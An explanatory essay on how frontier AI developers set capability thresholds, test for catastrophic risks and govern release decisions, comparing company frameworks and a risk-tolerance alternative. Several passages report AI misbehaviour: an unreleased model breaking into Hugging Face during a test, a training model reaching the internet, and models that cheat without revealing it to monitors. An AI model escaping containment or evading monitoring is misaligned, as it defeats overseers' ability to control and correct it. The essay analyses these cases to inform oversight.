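# How frontier AI developers identify and assess catastrophic risks, and the case for doing it as an industry

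## What a safety framework contains and how such frameworks came about

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The skill in biology or programming that makes such a model useful to a laboratory could also help someone make a weapon or shut down a power grid. Most of the large American developers therefore publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which catastrophic risks they look for in their models, how they test for them, and what they will do to reduce any risks the tests reveal. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework.

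A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, but people disagree about how large. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars in damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, puts the harm in the tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. An attack that killed 200 people and did little other damage would be catastrophic under the Californian definition but not the British one.

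### From a first worry to a release decision

Most frameworks cover the same topics in roughly the same order, and nearly everyone uses the example of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

A developer starts with a vague worry, for example that its model has become good at biology. To make the worry specific, the developer builds a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm, by which steps, and what the AI system would contribute. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts either start from the disaster (someone releases a pathogen) and work back to how an AI model could have helped, or start from the model's abilities and work forward, and good threat modelling does both. They consult biosecurity specialists, hold workshops and run tabletop exercises to produce a set of scenarios. In one of Meta's scenarios, a small group with low or moderate skill learns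 to carry out complex laboratory protocols reliably. In another, a well-resourced group of experts scales up production of a high-impact agent. These need separate treatment because a novice mostly lacks practical know-how, which an expert already has.

To include a risk in a framework, the Forum says that the harm should be severe, that a credible path should lead to it, and that it should happen quickly or be impossible to reverse. The model must also add marginal risk, meaning risk beyond a chosen baseline such as what a search engine already offers. Biological weapons easily meet the criteria for severity and irreversibility, but it takes work to determine whether a given model adds much to what a search engine offers.

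Next the developer writes down a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the whole structure as a nested set of if-then commitments, in which the company takes a specified measure if the model crosses a specified threshold. Companies set each threshold before any model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum believes this keeps them from paying for safeguards too early or leaving the debate about them until too late.

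The next step is assessment. Zhang groups the methods for testing misuse into three types. The first is automated testing, in which the model answers hundreds of questions. One virology test, for example, has 322 scenario questions, written by PhD-level virologists, about practical laboratory skills. The second is expert red-teaming, in which specialists pose as attackers and try to get useful help from the model. The third, uplift trials, comes closest to testing the actual concern. Researchers compare a group that has access to the model with one that doesn't, to measure uplift, which is how much using the model increases someone's ability to cause harm. In a trial that Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities published in March 2026, novices with access to several frontier models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. This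 is a large effect, but the trial tested knowledge, and an attacker would also need to be able to grow the pathogen.

If the model crosses the line, the developer adds safeguards, which are any measures that reduce risk. Some restrict what users can get from the model, such as training it to refuse, monitoring for suspicious requests, and limiting who has access. Others protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters.

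The developer then applies a second threshold, this time to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, rather than to the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the threshold for acceptable development or deployment. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it attaches no number to the phrase, so whether they do is a matter of judgment. The developer may release the model generally with safeguards on, release it only to verified users, or not release it publicly at all. Anthropic chose the last option for its Mythos model in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. For a model at OpenAI's higher "Critical" level, the company promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

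This last step is different for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Zhang points out that the developer cannot recall such a model after release, monitor how people use it or update its filters, and that a determined user can train its refusals away. The developer therefore loses much of what it would have relied on at the safeguards stage.

A framework's governance rules set out who makes the judgement and who can check it. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews threat models and safeguards, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. Reviewers for the *Index* (2026) complained that OpenAI's leadership can override its advisory group, and that outsiders cannot tell which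 body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. Governance also covers the model card, which a company publishes with a new model to report its test results, and the rules for revising the framework itself.

### Twelve frameworks compared

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared the published frameworks element by element in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The newest edition is from December 2025, and there is no later one in METR's list of posts, which runs into the autumn of 2026. The table compares its counts for five elements with those in the March 2025 edition, which covered the same twelve companies.

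| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Frameworks without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Schedule for evaluations | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
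| Accountability measures | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | none |

Six companies have all five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. Cohere, whose framework mostly covers risks to its business customers, has only the fifth.

These counts record whether a passage exists, not how strict it is. Accountability gets a perfect score partly because METR asks only for an intention to set up oversight. The Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Those four are half of the eight companies that METR counts as having conditions for halting. Some of the difference is due to dates. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index of the documents, now shows version 3.4. In OpenAI's case,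 though, both organisations apparently read the same text of April 2025. METR found a condition for halting in it, while a reviewer for the Institute found that it lets OpenAI adjust the requirements according to what competitors do. Both findings can be right, but "8 of 12" on its own gives too strong an impression of the companies' commitments to halt.

### From voluntary pledge to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, while it was still ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. METR dates its public post on "responsible scaling policies" to 26 September that year, and Anthropic published the first company policy the same month. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework later that year.

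The idea became an industry norm at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had a detailed one. Four more companies signed later. Five of the twelve frameworks in Zhang's survey are dated between 6 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the follow-up summit in Paris.

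Until then, a company that broke its framework, or never wrote one, risked little beyond embarrassment. The European Union's AI Act changed this by requiring developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks from them. In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted in METR, 2025). California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The duty to comply matters most because it lets a regulator hold a company to its own promises, even though the company still drafts them. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible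 Scaling Policy.

### Who has a framework and who has none

Zhang found the same twelve developers with published frameworks on 21 April 2026 that METR had counted a year before.

| Developer | Framework | Version in force on 21 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | v3.1, April 2026 (v3.4 since) |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
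| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | v3.0, September 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | v1.0, July 2024 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | v2.0, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | August 2024 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 |
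| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | v2, April 2025 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 2025 |

Seven of these texts date from February 2025 or earlier, although METR found that all twelve provide for updates. Nine of the companies are American, counting Google DeepMind with its parent. The others are Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea.

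No Chinese developer is on the list. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025); 01.AI and MiniMax joined afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed, and as of June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no framework at either company or at Z.ai. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the risks of current models, but the framework does not commit any company to follow it.

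The French developer Mistral signed the commitments at Seoul and, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU's Code as well. Yet the Future of Life Institute could find no published framework from Mistral in June 2026. The Code commits signatories to adopt a framework, so Mistral may have one that it has not published. Meta has a framework but, as of January 2026, had declined to sign the Code.

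According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page from late 2025, the remaining Seoul signatories without a framework are Inflection AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Many of the developers without a framework, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Mistral, are known for open-weight models. These developers most need to get the decision right before release, and the public knows least about how they make it.

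People who want every developer to have a framework disagree about what it should contain and who should enforce it. Most developers hold that each company knows its own models best and should set its own capability thresholds. Specialists in risk management would start as older hazardous industries do, by stating how much risk is tolerable and working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Others treat safety as a public good, which one firm can use without leaving less for the rest and which is hard to withhold from anyone, and conclude that companies should manage these risks jointly and openly. Advocates of outside verification doubt that any of these approaches will work until independent bodies check companies' claims and the law requires companies to submit to those checks.

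## The developers' view: each company sets capability thresholds

Developers who set their own thresholds argue, first, that nobody can yet estimate how likely the harms they worry about are. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the nearest thing the companies have to a joint defence of their method, the Frontier Model Forum argues that frontier AI has little history to draw on, that its failures may take forms nobody has seen before, and that the outcome depends on how people and institutions react. To estimate the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, a company would have to guess how many people want to cause one, how many of them would ask a chatbot for help, and how many would fail for reasons unrelated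 to the chatbot, none of which it can observe from inside the company.

A developer can test what its model does, for example by asking it to troubleshoot a laboratory protocol, and repeat the test after changing the training. The amount of computing power used in training is also easy to measure, but the Forum prefers capability tests. Better training methods have produced small models with abilities that a compute limit would miss, and the same limit would make evaluators test many large but harmless models. Capability thresholds are a compromise, closer to the harm than compute and easier to measure than risk. They miss much of how people will use a model after release, and the Forum accepts that limits on risk itself would be a more direct basis for decisions once someone can estimate risk reliably. The case for capability thresholds therefore gets weaker as methods of estimating risk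 improve.

The developers also claim to know their own models better than anyone else. A developer has the model before outsiders do, can test it at any point in training, and can watch its own staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long stretches. During limited internal use, the company saw failures that its pre-release tests had not caught. It suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. An outside evaluator with a few weeks on the finished model would probably have missed these failures, since OpenAI's own tests did.

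But a developer can know its model better than anyone else does and still misjudge it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The whole method depends on the developer's judgement of its model's capabilities, and here that judgement was wrong in the dangerous direction, though perhaps nobody outside the company would have guessed better.

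### From a risk domain to a threshold

Many developers have general policies for ordinary AI risks, and a safety framework adds a stricter layer for a few extreme ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains why so few qualify. The Forum's criteria are severity, a credible path to harm, added risk beyond existing tools, and speed or irreversibility. The last criterion is the main reason developers assess these risks in advance, when evidence is thin. A company can notice a slow harm and fix the model, but a sudden one leaves no time for that. The Forum says that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely and that developers should avoid becoming too speculative, but it gives no rule for telling credible risks from speculative ones.

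To find candidate risks, companies commission forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, survey experts, and study how earlier technologies caused harm. Some also look at how people use models already on the market, and consult specialists in fields their frameworks don't yet cover. Developers voluntarily share some of their findings with one another.

This process has produced three domains that meet the criteria. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons qualify because a model could give people with few resources an ability that only a few well-funded groups had before. Cyberattacks qualify because they could hit many critical systems at once. Advanced autonomous behaviour covers the fears that a system could pursue aims its developers never intended, or automate AI research so fast that nobody has time to deal with the other risks. The Forum has no precedents to cite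 for this third domain and says there are no established methods for assessing it. When the Forum published its report in June 2025, thirteen months before the Hugging Face break-in, this domain was the weakest of the three on credibility.

Every member of the Forum covers at least two of the three domains. What companies can study also affects which domains they choose. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework nominally covers nuclear weapons, but OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. The company argues that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The need for material and equipment is a reason to worry less about nuclear weapons,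 but the limits on unclassified study only explain why OpenAI can't find out how serious the risk is.

After choosing a domain, the company writes threat models, which break the route to harm into separate tasks. It then looks for the bottleneck, the task that stops people today. Suppose attackers can find the right scientific papers but can't get the laboratory work to succeed. A model that summarises papers well adds very little for them, but one that can explain why an experiment failed removes the obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists five kinds of task to test in biology: generating or judging ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, design and formulation, release, and biological research that the model does by itself. For each one, evaluators ask whether the model does significantly better than other available resources.

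The Forum cautions that an attacker who has the information may still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore treats a crossed threshold mainly as a trigger for closer study and stronger safeguards, not as proof that an attack has become feasible.

To turn the bottleneck into a threshold, the company has to decide who the model would help, what they could then do, what to compare the model with, and how much help is too much. In May 2025, the Forum's members answered the first three questions for biology as follows, though Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since issued new versions.

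| Company | Whom the model would help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone without subject expertise | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic (lower of two levels) | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass-casualty event | No baseline named in the threshold |
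| Meta (one of several scenarios) | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft ("High") | A person of medium skill | Develop and deliver a known threat | Tools and information available now |
| OpenAI ("High") | A novice with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |

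The differences between these thresholds matter more than the Forum suggests. It presents them as slight variations on a single threshold, which is whether the model significantly helps non-experts to make or use a biological weapon. Microsoft rates a model "Critical", its top level and above "High", if the model greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known threat. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant technical background, and seems to fall somewhere between Microsoft's low-skilled and medium-skilled actors. "High" ratings for biology from two companies therefore don't necessarily mean that they found the same thing.

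The choice of baseline can change the result even more. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so the help that any modern chatbot gives counts towards the threshold. Microsoft compares them with whatever is available now, including open-weight models. As those improve, each new model adds less to them, so capabilities can grow a lot over a series of models without any one model reaching the threshold. The Forum recognises that a fixed year avoids this problem, but worries that a fixed baseline will become too inflexible as the world changes.

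Every company uses a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe how much help is too much. The Forum admits that nobody has defined these words and that developers therefore have to use their judgement, which makes results hard to compare between companies.

Next the company tests the model. Before testing, OpenAI picks scores that would indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. It says some tests can rule out a crossing, but a high score doesn't establish one. A high score therefore leads OpenAI to do slower and more expensive work, such as red-teaming by human experts and evaluation by outside firms. OpenAI also treats the best performance its testers can get from a model as a lower bound on its capability, since users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. In some cases where it still couldn't rule out a crossing, OpenAI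 has treated the model as having crossed the threshold.

This last rule, the margin of safety, is probably the best feature of the method because it requires caution when a company is unsure. OpenAI followed it in August 2026, when it paused internal work on its Astra model on preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyber. But the margin has no stated size. OpenAI calls its final decision a "holistic judgment", and outsiders cannot tell how much doubt triggers the rule.

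The next step is to choose safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. For models that fall under the newer legal document, OpenAI also promises to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and to name conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Naming these conditions is useful because the company then knows in advance what new information should prompt it to reassess the risk.

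### The rules in force in December 2026

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and come from its Preparedness Framework, which the company has said it wants to replace. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August 2026, says that the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra had raised the company's concern. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says, more mildly, that the company was looking to "evolve" the framework.

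OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 thresholds by the start of December. On 1 September it applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra. On 28 September it said it was working on a framework for safety documentation during training, and in November it described new review procedures, but neither seems to replace the thresholds.

OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its written policy. Constantin describes a new monitoring system that samples every token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The system adds about 20% to the computing power needed, a significant burden for a company in a race. OpenAI's willingness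 to accept that burden supports the view that developers will restrain themselves without an outside order, though it made the change only in response to a break-in.

OpenAI now has two frameworks. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but it has named the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that fulfils its duties under California's SB 53. If OpenAI changed only the Preparedness Framework, the promises that a Californian regulator can enforce would probably stay the same until it also amended the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for major changes to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days.

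*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the three leading companies in July 2026. It used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from September 2025, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's, from February 2026. Anthropic has since replaced that version with 3.4.

Meta's earlier framework, which version 2.0 replaced in April 2026, took a different approach. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta started with the disasters it wanted to prevent and rated each model "Moderate", "High" or "Critical" by how much it could help cause one under the planned form of release. The same model could therefore get a worse rating if anyone could download and modify it than if Meta kept it on its own servers. This makes sense for a company that has released open-weight models, because a capability threshold alone doesn't account for the form of release. According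 to METR, xAI's December 2025 framework lacks both conditions for halting development and a schedule for evaluations.

### Two ways to word a cyber threshold

OpenAI's cyber thresholds show how much depends on the wording. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Both thresholds depend on what the model can do, whether or not anyone would come to harm.

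Google DeepMind's threshold depends on harm. A model crosses it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. (Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without ever having set a threshold for it.)

Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model might break into a medium-sized company's network overnight without human direction. OpenAI would rate the model High because it had automated an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind would have to assess how much additional damage would follow. Criminal gangs may already break into as many networks as they can handle, limited by the work of negotiating ransoms and laundering the money. In that case, the model would save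 them effort but hardly increase total damage, so it would not cross Google DeepMind's threshold.

It also seems possible for a model to fall below OpenAI's High threshold even though the expected harm could be severe. For example, a model that can't run an attack by itself might give a skilled team the one missing piece of a plan to shut down a power grid. Someone reading OpenAI's definition strictly could rate that model below High because it hasn't automated anything or helped anyone attack at a larger scale.

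| | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An ability of the model | Extra harm expected from the model's help |
| Baseline for comparison | None stated | A world without generative AI |
| What evaluators must know | Whether the model can do the task | Who would use it, how often, and with what damage |
| Automated break-ins that add little damage | Crossed | Not crossed |
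| Expert help with one severe attack | Perhaps not crossed | Crossed |

OpenAI's wording is much easier to test. Researchers have built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, and completing the attack is fairly direct evidence that a model has reached High. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold also requires estimates of the number of attackers, their chance of success against real defenders, and the cost of each attack. Anterola and colleagues call this a problem of translation and propose converting both thresholds into expected yearly damage. They think this can work for OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's single level, since the two describe roughly the same harm. OpenAI's Critical has no counterpart at the other two companies.

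Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what people care about, but it is hard to reconcile with the developers' own argument. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, nobody can say when a model has added expected harm at severe scale. In practice the company presumably tests abilities and judges the rest, much as OpenAI does, but its threshold doesn't specify which abilities would be enough.

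Even a threshold based on capabilities leaves the company that wrote it room for interpretation. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that Astra meets the Critical threshold because, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. This summary omits two conditions in the formal definition, that the flaws be of all severity levels and that the systems be critical. OpenAI may have been writing for a general audience. If it did read its threshold loosely, that was the more cautious choice, since a stricter reading would have made it easier to keep Astra at High. But nothing in the framework would stop a company from interpreting the next threshold in a less cautious way.

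### OpenAI's reviews at three stages

A framework that applies only at release does little about a model that does harm before then, as the one that broke into Hugging Face did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. At each stage OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

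In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model to behave, so it relies mostly on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what the model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. To test the containment, OpenAI has teams of its own strongest models try to escape, reach the live internet, or contact other agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This test is sensible because containment only has to hold against models about as strong as the one inside it, but it assumes that the models doing the testing try as hard as they can.

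OpenAI had reason to use several layers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November document, a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September because of a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into network locations. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. This control is part of the system that runs all the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

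OpenAI loosens containment during internal deployment, because employees use the model for real work and it is of little use without access to data and systems. Staff can connect it to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more at this stage on the model's own alignment (its tendency to do what people intend), system-level protections and real-time monitoring. The company watches in particular for models that get around security restrictions or send sensitive data where it shouldn't go. OpenAI says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

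The monitoring works only if the model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour, for example if it writes "I could cheat here" in its working notes. A model that cheats without writing it down is harder to catch. OpenAI therefore measures how easily monitors can catch a model's misbehaviour, both during training and before deployment. The last stage is external deployment, when people and organisations outside the company get access. Alignment and system-level controls matter most at this stage too.

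This extends the threshold method. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, whereas the three stages apply earlier and cover the setting as well as the model. It is less clear how independent the reviews are. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee "may" review and oversee the decisions, which doesn't commit them to doing so every time.

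OpenAI also wants to support these decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A threshold lets the company go ahead unless tests find a dangerous ability, whereas a safety case requires it to show that going ahead is safe, so missing evidence counts against it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

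AI safety cases are not as rigorous as those for nuclear plants. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Seven weeks later, in November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. These were probably early versions, in which case both statements can be true.

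### Whether the thresholds are arbitrary

Anterola and colleagues object that companies have produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". For example, OpenAI's biological thresholds use 2021 as a baseline and Anthropic's used 2023, but the text of the thresholds includes no reason for either year. Anterola and colleagues also note that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can then choose a weaker threshold and still claim to be as careful as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to follow.

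One reply from the developers is that thresholds prevent ad hoc decisions. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds set in advance, a company would weigh benefits against risks afresh for each model and would find it harder to be consistent. This is true, but it doesn't address the critics' question of why a threshold is set where it is, since a threshold set years in advance can still be arbitrary.

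The agreement on biology is a better reply. Six companies arrived at nearly the same threshold, and the Forum discussed it with academics, government officials and industry. If each company had picked a danger at random, they would not all have picked help for non-experts. But their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent choices would be, because the companies belong to the same body and can read one another's frameworks. They also agree only on which ability to worry about, not on how much of it is too much. The reply hardly works for cyber, where one of the three leading companies has no threshold.

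Anterola and colleagues, perhaps without intending to, lend some support to the developers' statement in 2025 that nobody could estimate these risks well. In 2026 they made a careful attempt to replace the companies' wording with numbers. For biology, they concluded that the evidence is too thin to support a number. For cyber, they produced a calculation, but they describe its inputs as their own assumptions, chosen for illustration. It starts from an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

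This argument supports using capability thresholds, but it doesn't justify a company's silence about how it chose them. OpenAI could explain why it compares its models with 2021, or why a novice in its definition has some technical training, without estimating any probabilities. The claim that nobody can estimate the harm also fits poorly with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. If so, OpenAI has some figures and can argue only that they are too rough to publish or rely on. That may well be right, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing the figures.

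OpenAI's leaders have started to argue for going beyond thresholds that each company sets alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose capability limits as part of common safety standards. Before its models passed each limit, a company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that it could still monitor what its models do. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce these requirements.

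They would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. Like training compute, perplexity is a single number that is easy to state but a poor indicator of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. Pachocki concedes, in InfoCom's account, that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. The figures OpenAI has published so far come from its own internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

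## The risk-management view: set a tolerance and model the path to harm

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft makers to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of non-stop flying. Engineers then work out how reliable each part has to be. Risk-management specialists think AI developers should work in the same order. A company would begin by setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated if possible as a likelihood and a severity. It would then decide which model abilities call for which safeguards.

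Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for doing this in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Nearly all of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They criticise developers for writing safety frameworks with hardly any reference to the risk-management literature, and are most concerned that the frameworks lack a risk tolerance. A company that never says how much risk is too much can let the risk rise a little with every model, while its safeguards fall further behind, without breaking its own rules. They argue that such a company still has an implicit tolerance, because it accepts some level of risk each time it decides that its safeguards are good enough, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell what that level is.

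In the Seoul commitments of 2024, the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Most of them then set thresholds for their models' capabilities instead, which is arguably less than they promised.

### Pairing an ability with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues prefer a numerical tolerance, such as less than a given percentage chance per year of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to measure, a company could describe a scenario and set a maximum probability for it. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The 10% is only an illustration. Companies don't publish such figures, and one reason may be that a number like this would startle the public.

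Nobody can measure risk directly, so the company uses two kinds of measurable indicator. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, usually a model's score on a test of some ability. A key control indicator is a sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the number of times a month users get around the model's refusals. The company pairs the two, so that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguard must reach a certain strength. In an example Campos and colleagues label as fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must have a specified level of security against theft. The pair is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

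Developers' frameworks already contain if-then rules, but a risk tolerance gives a reason for the numbers in them. Once a company has fixed any two of the tolerance, the model's level of ability and the strength of the safeguard, it can work out the third. For example, a tolerance of 1% and an ability score of 60% determine the minimum level of security, and the company must pause development until it reaches that level. Campos and colleagues say that, in practice, developers have few safeguards against the worst harms, so they would control the risk mainly by limiting what their models can do.

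To show that a pair keeps residual risk below the tolerance, the developer needs a risk model, which is a step-by-step estimate of how the AI's abilities turn into harm. Nuclear engineers do this with fault trees, which start from an accident and trace back through the failures that could combine to cause it, and event trees, which start from one failure and trace what could happen next. For AI, the steps might be that a criminal group finds a software flaw, writes malware to exploit it, gets into a company's network and collects a ransom. The developer estimates the chance of each step with the safeguard in place, combines the estimates, and compares the result with the tolerance.

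The tests should come from the same risk modeling. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. A score on a test made of those tasks would correspond to a real-world risk, unlike a score on Cybench. Indicators can also stop being useful quickly. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench for their risk model because the best AI systems already scored about 93%.

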